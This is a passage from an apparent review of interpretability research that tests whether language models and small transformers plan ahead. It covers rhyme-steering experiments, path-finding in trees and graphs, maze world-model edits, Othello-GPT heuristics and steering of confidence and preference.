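A model has nothing to plan if its prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the newline after the third line, edited the activations there, and let the models write the whole fourth line. He kept the edit in place as they wrote, so attention could have carried its effect to the end of the line.

The injected word usually came first in the line. With the smaller Gemma CLT, which has 426,000 features, "around" was the first word in 703 of 720 edited lines and in none of the unedited ones. With Llama, "that" came first in 470 of 540 edited lines. The effect was weaker with a larger Gemma CLT that has separate features for individual words, where "can" came first in 366 of 720 lines. Only Qwen showed almost no effect.

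A typical edited line, "Around the beach he soon found out," opens with the injected word but still ends in the poem's original rhyme. In Claude, by contrast, injecting "green" at the newline usually produced a line that ended in "green".

The capture also rules out the possibility that the edit failed to move the rhyme because it was too weak to affect the model. Damage is an unlikely explanation too, since heavily repetitive lines were about as common in edited as in unedited text for Gemma's smaller CLT and for Llama.

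But the features themselves could explain the capture. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a completed line to find features involved in producing it. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open CLTs on his hardware, so he compared each feature's output direction with the vocabulary and grouped the features by the sound of the word they promoted. This method finds features that push a word into the output, so we would expect them to produce that word immediately. A feature that represents "around" as the word that will end the line later could have a different output direction, and both the search and the count of active features would then miss it.

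### When a repeated word counts as a new rhyme

Jacopin had decided in advance to count a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected word's rhyme group. By that rule, the edit seemed to have a slight effect with the smaller Gemma CLT, where redirected lines rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines merely repeated "around" at the end, so he recounted under five stricter rules. The table shows the original rule and three of the stricter ones.

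| What counts as a redirected line | Unedited lines | Edited lines |
|---|---|---|
| Last word rhymes with "around" or is "around" | 21 | 38 |
| Last word rhymes with "around" but is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| As in the first row, but "around" does not occur before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Last word rhymes with "around", which does not occur in the line | 17 | 0 |

Without the lines that end in "around" itself, the rise from 17 to 23 could easily be due to chance. Some of the 23 may also echo the "around" at the start of the line, as when the line ends with "found".

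Jacopin also argues, from the results under the strictest rules, that the edit removes rhymes the model would otherwise produce. The counts do not support this. Since 703 of the 720 edited lines contain "around", the rule in the last row leaves only 17 lines that could qualify. At the unedited rate, fewer than one of those would have the rhyme, so finding none is weak evidence that the edit removes them. The comparison of 17 with 23 is fairer, and it shows no clear change.

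The other three set-ups had at most four redirected lines each under the original rule. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of between 1.3% and 6.1%, depending on the set-up. It therefore rules out anything close to the 70% success rate in Claude, at least with these features.

### Patching the newline

Activation patching doesn't require choosing features. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the activations at the newline after that word from one poem into the other, at every layer at once, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

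As with Ma and Rui's pairs, the patch could transfer little besides information about that one word. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch. This difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4%. Patching one layer at a time changed the rhyme in 10 cases. When Ma and Rui patched the newline at all layers in Gemma-3-27B, two thirds of the lines took the new rhyme.

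The newline activations differed between the two poems, so the token held some information about the word before it. The patch also slightly affected the next token. With the patch, 33 new lines began with the word that ended the other poem's third line, compared with 4 without it. Gemma evidently did not use this information to choose the rhyme several words later.

Jacopin ran several controls on the patching. Copying a poem's own activation back into it had no effect, and neither did patching a token in the middle of the third line, where the two poems were still identical. An earlier version of the code failed the second check, which revealed a bug. When the other poem's third line ended in a word with the same rhyme, the patch did not reliably change how often Gemma rhymed.

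The controls did not include patching the last word of the third line. In most of the models Ma and Rui tested, patching the corresponding word redirected the rhyme. A similar result here would have shown that these poems and sample sizes could reveal a successful redirection. The newline patch also left that word unchanged, so the model could still use it. If Gemma stores a copy of the rhyme at the newline but relies more on the word itself, this test would not detect the copy.

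### From "replicated" to "not recovered"

The April paper used its sweeps to support a broader theory called prolepsis, which holds that a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry the commitment to the output, and no later layer corrects it. To test whether the commitment could be reversed, Jacopin injected "around" at the last token of a Gemma prompt and then injected "back" in later layers at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 46% to 51%, while that of "back" stayed near zero.

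This shows that one injected word can survive the injection of another. But Jacopin supplied the supposed commitment himself, right next to the output, so the result is weak evidence about whether Gemma would keep a rhyme it had selected on its own.

Jacopin also drew different conclusions from failed edits in the two papers. In April, six methods that edited the residual stream, including patching, never made the target word the model's top choice. He took this as a sign that only a CLT could reveal the plan. In September, he treated the failure of patching as evidence against that idea. The later reading is more convincing, because the patch replaced everything at the newline, including anything a CLT might have found there.

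Still, in the September paper Jacopin claims only that his tests did "not recover" a plan at the newline, and he avoids the word "refute". The steering and feature counts could have missed a plan, as explained above, and the patching covers only one model. Llama rhymed too rarely on the necessary poems, in 0% to 8% of lines, for a redirection to be measurable. Jacopin also worked alone and used few prompts, although he has published the code and data.

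Model size may explain the difference from Claude. Jacopin estimates that Claude is 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size in Qwen-3. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Ma and Rui also found no effect at the newline in most of the much larger models they tested.

An earlier version of the September paper concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin kept improvisation only as a possible explanation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* supports it by classifying Gemma-2-2B's carrot couplet as improvised. Improvisation fits the regeneration test by Maar and colleagues less well, because even in Gemma-2-2B the words before the rhyme already made that rhyme more likely. If Gemma prepares its rhyme by attending to the previous line's last word, editing the newline would leave the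 rhyme unchanged.

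## Transformers trained to find paths in trees and graphs

In a path-finding task, the researcher generates a graph, which is a set of nodes with one-way edges between them, and trains a small transformer to find a route from a start node to a goal. The researcher knows the correct route, every wrong turn, and how many steps ahead the network must look to avoid each one. If an edit swaps one node in the network's plan for another, the graph determines what the network should do next. Researchers who edit a planned rhyme cannot predict exactly what the model should write instead, because a line of verse can end well in many ways.

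### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave an early detailed account of such a network in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They used binary trees with 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children and only one route leads from the root to any other node. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root, and the network has to write out the path from root to goal. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children.

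The transformer had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees of this size, so the network cannot have memorised them.

The first step is the hard one, because the network must choose a child of the root before it has written anything else. If it worked downwards, it might have to explore both branches. Working upwards from the goal is easier, since every node has only one parent. Take an invented tree with seven nodes and these edges:

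A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E, E → F, E → G

The root is A and the goal is G, so the correct path is A, C, E, G. According to Brinkmann and colleagues' account, the network would find the first step like this:

| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, and copies the goal to the final position | G |
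| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in G and copies its start | G, E |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in E and copies its start | G, E, C |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in C and copies its start | G, E, C, A |

The climb has now reached A, so the next step is C, the node found just before A. The researchers call this backward chaining. The first layer only prepares the edges, which leaves five layers for climbing, so this method can reach goals up to five edges away.

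### Testing each layer of the climb

Probes supported the first row of the table. After layer 1, a linear probe at the end of an edge identified the whole edge with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer. A probe at the final position identified the goal equally well.

For the later layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching in which the edit should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. They hypothesised that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. In the example, the head in layer 3 writes C, so the donor could be any tree in which C lies two edges above the goal, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. They measured how much of the network's performance survived:

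recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

The L terms are the prediction errors of the patched network, of uniform guessing, and of the unedited network. The share is 1 if the patch doesn't increase the error and 0 if the patched network does no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, it was close to 1 for every head. If a head had also carried other information that the network needed about its own tree, the swap should have increased the error and lowered the share.

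This is strong evidence about what each head contributes, but the edit does not give the network a new plan. In the example, a redirecting edit would replace C with B in the output of layer 3. Layer 4 should then climb from B to A, and the network should write B as its first step. Brinkmann and colleagues report no such test.

### Paths longer than five edges

When the goal is further away, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at positions that hold nothing the task requires, such as commas. The researchers call these positions register tokens. For example, if the final position has reached B by climbing from G through C, and a register token has stored the path from A through E to B, the network can join the two paths at B and move up several edges at once.

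A probe at the register tokens decoded the predicted fragments after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers patched these positions with activations from another tree. The patch had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little on paths of five, but it had a significant effect on longer ones. The model therefore uses the stored fragments when a path is too long for the single climb to complete.

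They do not fully account for the network's behaviour on long paths. The heads in the last two layers also use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Each edge these heads attend to lowers the score of the node it ends in and raises the score of the node it starts from. The heads ignore edges that start at the current node, so its children's scores are not lowered, and those with children of their own have their scores raised. The heuristic does not check whether a child leads to the goal, but it often gives the right answer because a 16-node tree with a long path has few other branches.

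The researchers analysed only one network, and only on prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upwards, although they had trained it on shuffled lists. The limit of one edge per layer also doesn't apply to all transformers. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer solved three-step problems perfectly, though its accuracy fell to 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step ones. A network that climbed one edge per layer, as Brinkmann's did, could not have solved the three-step problems, because it would have had only two layers left after the first.

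### Merging sets of reachable nodes

The networks that Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* work mainly by combining fragments. The graphs contain no cycles, but a node may have several parents, so more than one route may lead to the goal. The network only has to name the next node on any route to the goal.

The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network must explore before identifying the right branch. They defined it as the length of the correct path or the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. In the seven-node tree, the correct path from A to G has three edges, but the wrong branch through B ends after two, so the lookahead is 2.

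Most random graphs have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and networks trained on them did poorly on harder examples. When the training graphs covered every lookahead up to 20 equally, and simple heuristics no longer helped, a six-layer network solved the task almost perfectly. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also worked on lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not on larger ones.

Saparov and colleagues proposed that each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. In the seven-node tree, A's position might store C while C's position stores E. Copying C's set into A's adds E to the nodes reachable from A. If every position does this at once, the distance covered can double with each layer, from one edge to two, four and eight. The network can also do this in reverse, storing the nodes that lead to each node.

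To trace this in a trained network, the researchers worked backwards from the answer:

1. They set individual attention weights in the last layer to zero or to a high value, and kept those whose change lowered the score of the predicted node.
2. They repeated this in earlier layers, looking for weights that affected the important weights in the last layer or the answer itself.
3. They changed one node's label or erased one position in the input, to find out which information each important weight depended on.
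4. They checked whether an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path to the final position.

They applied this to 2,000 graphs and found the merging algorithm in almost all examples for the trained networks, but not for an untrained network. The merges often used smaller sets than were available. This would explain the failure beyond a lookahead of 14, since training would not teach a network the largest merges if it could solve the training examples without them.

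The method discards attention operations that do not fit the proposed algorithm, so it can show that a merging route exists but cannot rule out other mechanisms. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also use heuristics. They edited attention weights and inputs rather than the stored sets. A more direct test would be to add the goal to the set of a wrong branch and check whether the network then takes that branch.

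### Failure on larger graphs

The algorithm is efficient, but the networks often failed to learn it. When eight-layer networks were trained 14 times on each graph size, the share of runs that learned even the training examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not reliably need less training on graphs of up to 31 nodes. Letting the network write out its exploration step by step made the task easier, but the network still struggled on larger graphs. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) suggests one reason. In a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, the record of visited children is scattered through the text, and the network has to collect it before deciding whether to turn back.

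Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would probably not produce robust search, though they left open whether much larger models might behave differently. Later work suggests that the training objective is part of the problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used star graphs with two paths of five nodes leading from the centre. Networks trained to predict one token at a time stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than choosing a path at random, while those trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% with half a million examples.

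Under ordinary training, the network is given the correct path so far, so it can predict most nodes by following the single edge from the last one. As a result, it gets little useful practice at making the first choice. Training it to predict further ahead makes this shortcut less useful. In a simplified two-layer version, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the node before it, which resembles Brinkmann's backward chaining. Huang and colleagues support this account with attention patterns and a proof, but they did not edit the path.

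### Blocking earlier steps in a block-stacking task

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for plans in two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B. Each prompt describes piles of coloured blocks and the target arrangement. The model fills in the missing colours in a plan with steps such as "pick-up ___" and "stack white on-top-of ___". After fine-tuning, the models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest plans, which had six blocks and six steps. The researchers analysed 400 correctly completed plans.

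At the first step, the best probe predicted the colour in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six colours. But the last step always puts a block into its final place, and the prompt already lists the final arrangement, so the probe could have relied on that information even if the model had stored no plan. The test set was also small, at about 80 examples.

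To test causation, Men and colleagues blocked attention to the colours in all earlier steps, then unblocked one step. Unblocking only the second step raised the probability of the correct colour in the sixth step by 0.24. Unblocking only the third step raised the probability of the correct colour in the fifth by 0.46. They argue that a greedy model, which considers only the next action, would not benefit from such distant steps.

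But a greedy model would also benefit from the earlier steps. To choose the next move, it has to work out where the blocks are now, and those steps record how they got there. If white has already moved to the table, for instance, the model needs that information whether or not it planned the move. The experiment therefore shows that the models use the written history, but it doesn't show that they stored future moves while writing it.

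The blocking was also incomplete. Men and colleagues set the tokens' keys to zero, which makes their attention scores zero, but these tokens still receive some attention after the softmax. Brinkmann and colleagues set the scores to minus infinity, which removes the attention completely.

### Redirecting a chain of ten steps

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) made the kind of edit missing from the earlier work. It studied a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of four layers several times. The network follows chains of ten relations between entities. A three-relation chain, for example, might lead from a book to its author, then to the author's teacher, then to the teacher's birthplace. The frontier is the entity the network has reached so far.

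The researchers used a probe to find the directions that encode the frontier entity, then replaced only that part of the activation with the corresponding part from another run:

h ← h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference along the entity directions. If the network uses the frontier to find the next entity, it should follow the rest of the chain from the new entity and reach a different, known endpoint. After edits in loops 1 to 4, the network gave this endpoint in at most 0.4% of cases before loop 5, but in 77.3% to 97.9% of cases at loop 5.

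This intervention is much closer to the Sokoban edits than causal scrubbing is, because the researchers installed a new intermediate state and the network completed the route from there. The result also revises the account in which the network takes one step per layer. A single pass through the four-layer block could carry the edit across several steps of the chain, and the number of steps depended on which loop the researchers edited. They tested only one trained network, though, and each chain specified the relation to follow at every step, so the network had no route to choose.

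### Is following the only path search?

The same objection applies to backward chaining in a tree. A network that climbs from G to E, then C, then A has only one option at each step, so it does not have to predict where B leads or reject it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) draws this distinction for star graphs, where a network can either search over the paths and backtrack from wrong ones or use the much simpler method of following the only path back from the goal.

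Backward chaining still does more than match a familiar pattern. Brinkmann's network builds a route through a tree it has never seen, with each step depending on the previous one, and the resulting plan guides the first move. But the single climb does not count as search under the definition used for the Sokoban and chess networks, which requires a choice between possible futures. The register tokens come closer, since they hold several fragments of which only some turn out to be useful. However, they come before the goal in the prompt, and tokens in this network cannot attend to later ones, so the network builds these fragments without any information about the goal. It then selects them because they overlap, without evaluating where each would lead.

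Saparov's networks have a better claim to comparing futures. They work out what is reachable from many nodes at once, and should favour a branch that can reach the goal over one that cannot. This comparison is very simple, since each branch has only two possible values. Training did not encourage finer comparisons, such as preferring shorter routes, because when several routes led to the goal, the researchers picked one at random as the correct answer.

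Success at finding paths does not by itself imply even this much. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, describe how a one-layer transformer can find routes through a single fixed graph by adding two stored values for each candidate node v:

score(v) = [the current node has an edge to v] + [v can reach the goal]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Only a node that satisfies both conditions scores 2, so choosing the highest-scoring node gives a valid step whenever one exists. The network has already stored in its weights which nodes can reach which, and it looks up the answer without searching. Editing the stored reachability of v could redirect the route as precisely as editing a search algorithm would. Path-finding experiments therefore provide better evidence about search when the graph is new in every prompt, as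 it was for Brinkmann's and Saparov's networks, because the network then has to work out at least part of the route while it runs.

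## Editing predicted outcomes and internal maps

Most of the edits described so far changed a plan, such as a Sokoban agent's route or the last word of a line of verse. A network may also represent what will follow from an action (a predicted outcome) and how the environment works, such as which squares of a maze connect (an internal map). The driver who plans to turn left at the church also expects to arrive by nine if she takes that road, and believes the road crosses the river.

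Editing a predicted outcome or a map is a stricter test of planning than editing a plan. A network can pass a plan-editing test by carrying out whatever plan it holds, because the edited plan already contains the new action. After an edit to its map, the network has to compute the new action itself. Similarly, if a driver is planning and hears on the radio that the bridge on her route is closed, she will stay out of the left lane and take the bypass, even though the announcement mentions neither.

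### Changing the reward or the route

Psychologists make both kinds of change to test whether people plan. In an experiment described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards. In one condition, the experimenters had swapped the rewards. In the other, they had swapped the third stimuli, each of which kept its old reward. Participants then chose between the two first stimuli, which they had not seen since the swap. Someone who had only learned that one of them was good would keep choosing it, while someone who thought through the whole sequence would switch.

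Switching after a change in reward is the weaker evidence of planning. An agent could store, for each state, how much time it expects to spend in every other state later on. This table, M, is called the successor representation, and it gives the value V of each state as follows:

V = Mr, where M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

T contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another in a single step, r contains the rewards, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reward Bases* shows that an agent with M in memory can recompute every value at once when r changes, without thinking through any steps. This is why *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes such choices as only "seemingly model-based".

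But M depends on T. If a corridor now leads somewhere else, the stored M is out of date, and the agent will keep choosing as before until it recalculates or relearns M. Editing the map can therefore reveal that an agent relies on stored predictions when editing the reward would not.

### Adding connections to a maze

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited the internal maps of two six-layer transformers, which they called Stan and Terry. The prompt lists the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives the start and the goal. The model writes out the path. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one solution. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry used rotary embeddings, which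 encode the distance between tokens.

In the first layer, some attention heads copy the two squares of each connection to the semicolon that follows. Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after this layer. They first looked for features that differed between mazes with and without a given connection, but this did not always work, because adding a connection can also change the route and the features that represent the route. They then trained decision trees, which classify by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict from a semicolon's features whether it followed a particular connection.

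Terry had one feature for each connection, while Stan also had a general feature shared by all connections. The researchers suggest that earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed because editing along a probe's single direction would also have changed the general feature.

To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They tested each connection on 200 mazes. For mazes the model had originally solved, they counted an edit as a success if the model then behaved as though the maze had changed. As a control, they inserted the SAE's reconstruction without an edit, which left the model's behaviour unchanged.

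In Stan, adding connections worked in 35% of cases and removing them never worked. Spies and colleagues plot Terry's success rates but don't give the figures, and they report that adding connections was generally more effective than removing them. They suggest that transformers may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

Stan's results do not support this explanation. Testing a removal required a maze with an extra connection, which made the prompt longer than any in training. Stan already failed to solve such mazes without the edit, so its failures are not evidence about the effect of removing features. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes only from Terry, where the two edits were not equally strong. An addition set the feature to its maximum value at every semicolon. A removal deleted it from the one semicolon where it was normally active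 and left the names of both squares in the prompt, where later layers might still have read them.

Stan's 35% result is better evidence than it may appear, because adding the feature gave Stan a maze with more connections than it could handle as text, yet it sometimes found the new path. Its later layers must therefore work at least partly from the features rather than the written list.

These edits show that both models use an internal map to find a path, since the edits do not specify one. Similarly, when researchers reversed the negative values that prune dead ends in the Sokoban network, its path ran through a wall. But the maze edits do not show that the models compare routes. Adding a connection to a fully connected maze without loops always creates a loop, which can give the model two routes to the goal. A model that worked backwards from the goal, as transformers trained on trees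 do, would reach the start by the shorter route first without comparing the two.

### Hiding the states between the agent and the goal

Unlike Stan and Terry, which received a complete list of connections, the three-layer transformers that Fang and Rajan (2025) trained in *From Memories to Maps* had to piece together an environment from experience. Each prompt contained a record of largely random exploration, with each token storing the state, action, next state and reward for one step. A final query token gave the agent's current state, and the network had to choose the best action. Every test environment used new random vectors for its states, so the network could learn about it only from the prompt.

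The environments included open five-by-five grids and branching mazes with up to 127 states. In the grids, the agent performed almost perfectly after finding the goal once. It also took previously unseen shortcuts in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance.

Fang and Rajan first tested whether the network stored the value of each state, which falls with distance from the goal. In the grids, probes predicted a value based on straight-line distance better than one based on the number of moves, although the agent could not move diagonally. In the branching mazes, probes could read the value reliably only within two or three steps of the goal. Fang and Rajan concluded that the agent did not choose its actions by value.

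Fang and Rajan then reasoned that an agent that plans a path must retrieve the states between itself and the goal when it chooses an action. For each of these states, they blocked attention from the query token to every memory containing that state, one layer at a time. In 50 environments of each type, this did not increase the error in the network's choice. They concluded that the network does not rely on path planning.

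This is convincing for the grids. Probes could read the agent's position and the angle to the goal, and the network seems to move in that direction. An open grid has no walls, so the agent doesn't need a path. Blocking memories near the agent or the goal in the second layer did increase the error, which shows that the method could detect information the network needed.

Further findings weaken the conclusion for the branching mazes. The memory tokens exchange information with one another before the query token reads them. In later layers, probes could detect whether a memory lay on the path from the root of the maze to the goal. Fang and Rajan suggest that the network marks this path by joining up steps backwards from the goal. In the last layer, the network could choose correctly even when the query token attended only to memories of the current state, as long as they lay on that path.

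By the time the network selected its output at the query token, the memories of the current state already contained the result of tracing the route. Fang and Rajan blocked only the query token's attention to the other states, which was too late to test whether the network had used them. Blocking attention between the memories would show whether the network needs the intermediate states to mark the path.

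Moving further down a branch is the best action in only six of the 127 states. The agent had a strong bias towards moving back up, so it needed the marked path mainly in those six states.

### Surprise and value

Experiments on predicted rewards have mostly removed a signal and measured how much worse the model performed. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice to reach a reward. The model improved over 30 rounds, and its choices resembled those of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the expected total reward Q of each action a in each state s. Q-learning updates its estimates using the temporal difference error:

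δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The temporal-difference error is the difference between what the agent expected and what it now expects after receiving the reward r and reaching the next state s′. One SAE feature had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Setting it to zero made the model play significantly worse and less like Q-learning. As a control, removing the feature with the lowest correlation with the error did not make the choices less like Q-learning.

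The feature represents surprise at what has just happened, which helps the model learn, rather than a prediction of where an action will lead. Removing it should make the model's choices worse, but there is no reason to expect the model to switch to any particular alternative.

The same limitation applies to *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would eventually solve a maths problem, then set to zero the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the probe. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over edits to four separate layers. Removing random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%, and the most damaging of the other three baselines reduced it to 65.8%. Accuracy on factual questions barely changed. But Xu and colleagues caution that the chosen neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually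 large activations, in which case removing them could disrupt reasoning whether or not they encode value.

### Confidence and preference

A model's confidence in an answer is a kind of predicted outcome, because it estimates whether the answer will turn out to be right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and an option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 questions that the model had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector should not reflect accuracy. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

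This is close to the required test, since a model that expects to be wrong should abstain. However, the vector may have contained the choice itself. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by this margin:

m = (highest probability of any answer) − (probability of abstaining)

The model always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever the margin m was negative. A vector built from differences in m could therefore simply represent "do not choose the fifth option". The researchers also calculated that changes in m accounted for 67.1% of the steering effect, but this does little to separate confidence from choice, because m determines the choice.

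*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adds to this doubt with a later experiment on Gemma 4 31B. Activations related to the model's stated confidence strongly predicted whether it would answer, but they were almost perpendicular to its representation of whether the answer was correct. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after the researchers removed the part of the vector that overlapped with confidence measured from the output probabilities. A signal can therefore affect whether a model answers without being a prediction that the answer is right.

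In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) edited how favourably Gemma-3-27B represented two tasks when it had to choose one to complete. They trained a probe to predict the model's preferences, then added the probe's vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the vector's sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

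The model evidently uses this direction to choose, but the edit marks one option as good without changing the outcome the model predicts for it. Gilg and colleagues also edited one task at a time. When both tasks were harmless, lowering the value of one was enough to make the model choose the other. But with only two options, avoiding one means choosing the other, so this doesn't show that the model compared their consequences.

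### A test with three doors

Direct tests of predicted outcomes are therefore scarce. None of these experiments edits a network's prediction of where a particular action leads and then checks whether the network switches to the action that is best under the edited prediction. A game-playing agent would suit such a test because the game's rules determine each action's outcome.

Suppose researchers train an agent to choose between doors A, B and C. Each door opens onto a corridor that leads to a room with a prize, and the corridors and prizes change every episode. In the test episode, the prizes behind A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 2 points, so the agent chooses A.

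The researchers then patch in the predicted prize for A from another episode, where the agent also chose A and the prizes were worth 4, 3 and 1. If the patch carried over the choice, the agent would still choose A. If it carried over only the prediction, an agent that compares outcomes should switch to B, which it chose in neither episode. As a control, the researchers repeat the patch from an episode where A was worth 8 points, which should change nothing.

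They can also edit the map by swapping the agent's representations of the corridors behind A and C. The table shows what two kinds of agent should do.

| Edit | Prizes behind A, B and C | Agent that works out each route afresh | Agent that has stored which room each door leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 6, 2 | A | A |
| Prize behind A patched to 4 | 4, 6, 2 | B | B |
| Prize behind A patched to 8 | 8, 6, 2 | A | A |
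| Corridors behind A and C swapped | 2, 6, 10 | C | A |

The researchers would have to try the map edit at several layers and moments, because the agent might trace the routes early and then stop using the map, as the network in the branching mazes seems to do. They could check the method on a system that is known to plan, such as the agent in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026). That agent simulates each possible action for a fixed number of steps, rejects any that would break a safety rule, and picks the one with the highest predicted value. If overwriting its predictions did not change its choice as expected, the test would be faulty.

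If an edit along a probe's direction did not change the trained agent's behaviour, the researchers should still try patching before concluding that the agent does not use the prediction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared how well directions detected and changed truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it.

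## What evidence would separate search from learned rules

A network could pass many of the tests described so far without searching. Suppose it has learned thousands of rules, each of which responds to a few squares or words and makes a small change to the activations. Together, these changes could produce a representation that looks like a plan, and later layers could act on it. A probe would detect this representation, and editing it would change the network's behaviour. Jenner and colleagues framed their chess study around this distinction between algorithms such as search and collections of simple heuristics. Research on the board game Othello shows what such a collection can look like inside a network.

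### A board built from local rules

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change sides. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that takes the moves played so far and predicts which moves are legal next. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to learn, but it needed to work out where the discs were.

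Linear probes can read from OthelloGPT's activations whether each square is blank, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". When researchers edit the activations to change these readings, the network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports almost perfect results from editing along the probes' directions. This is consistent with the network keeping a board in memory and updating it by the rules of the game.

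*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from the MATS research training programme, reached a different conclusion. The team's best guess was that the network computes the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, when someone plays on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, one rule shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. If B4 or C4 is "mine", this shift is wrong, and the network reaches the correct reading only in later layers. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

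The team also found neurons that detect the local patterns of discs that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the middle layers detected 75.2% of the 1,036 possible patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it promotes by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03%. These effects are specific but small, as we would expect if many rules each contribute to the prediction. The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

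Baldwin's edits therefore worked on a representation that the network probably builds from local rules. They show that later layers use the board representation, but not how earlier layers computed it. Local rules can produce a representation of a future action, such as "the agent will turn left here", as easily as one of the current board, such as "this disc is yours".

The team reports that the network's top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time, whereas a simple program that applied the rules of Othello would never predict an illegal move. If the errors occur in rare positions where the local rules give the wrong answer, they would support the heuristics account in a way that successful edits cannot.

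### Two networks on one grid

An invented example shows which edits could separate search from learned rules. An agent starts at S and can walk to a goal at G, which is worth 12 points. It loses 1 point for each move, and it can also stay at S and score 0. The symbol # marks a wall.

```
Familiar layout      New layout

. . . . .            . . . . .
S . # . G            S . . # G
. . # . .            . . . # .
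. . # . .            . . . # .
. . . . .            . . . . .
```

In both layouts, the route through the top gap takes 6 moves and earns 6 points, while the route through the bottom gap takes 10 moves and earns 2.

Suppose researchers train two networks, a search network and a lookup network, on grids where walls appear only in the middle column. The search network builds the possible routes from its internal map, scores each one as the prize minus the number of moves, and picks the route with the highest score. The lookup network reads the middle column and retrieves a stored route for that pattern of walls. It has entries for a wall with two gaps, a wall with one gap, and no wall. Both networks write the chosen route into the same kind of plan representation, which later layers follow.

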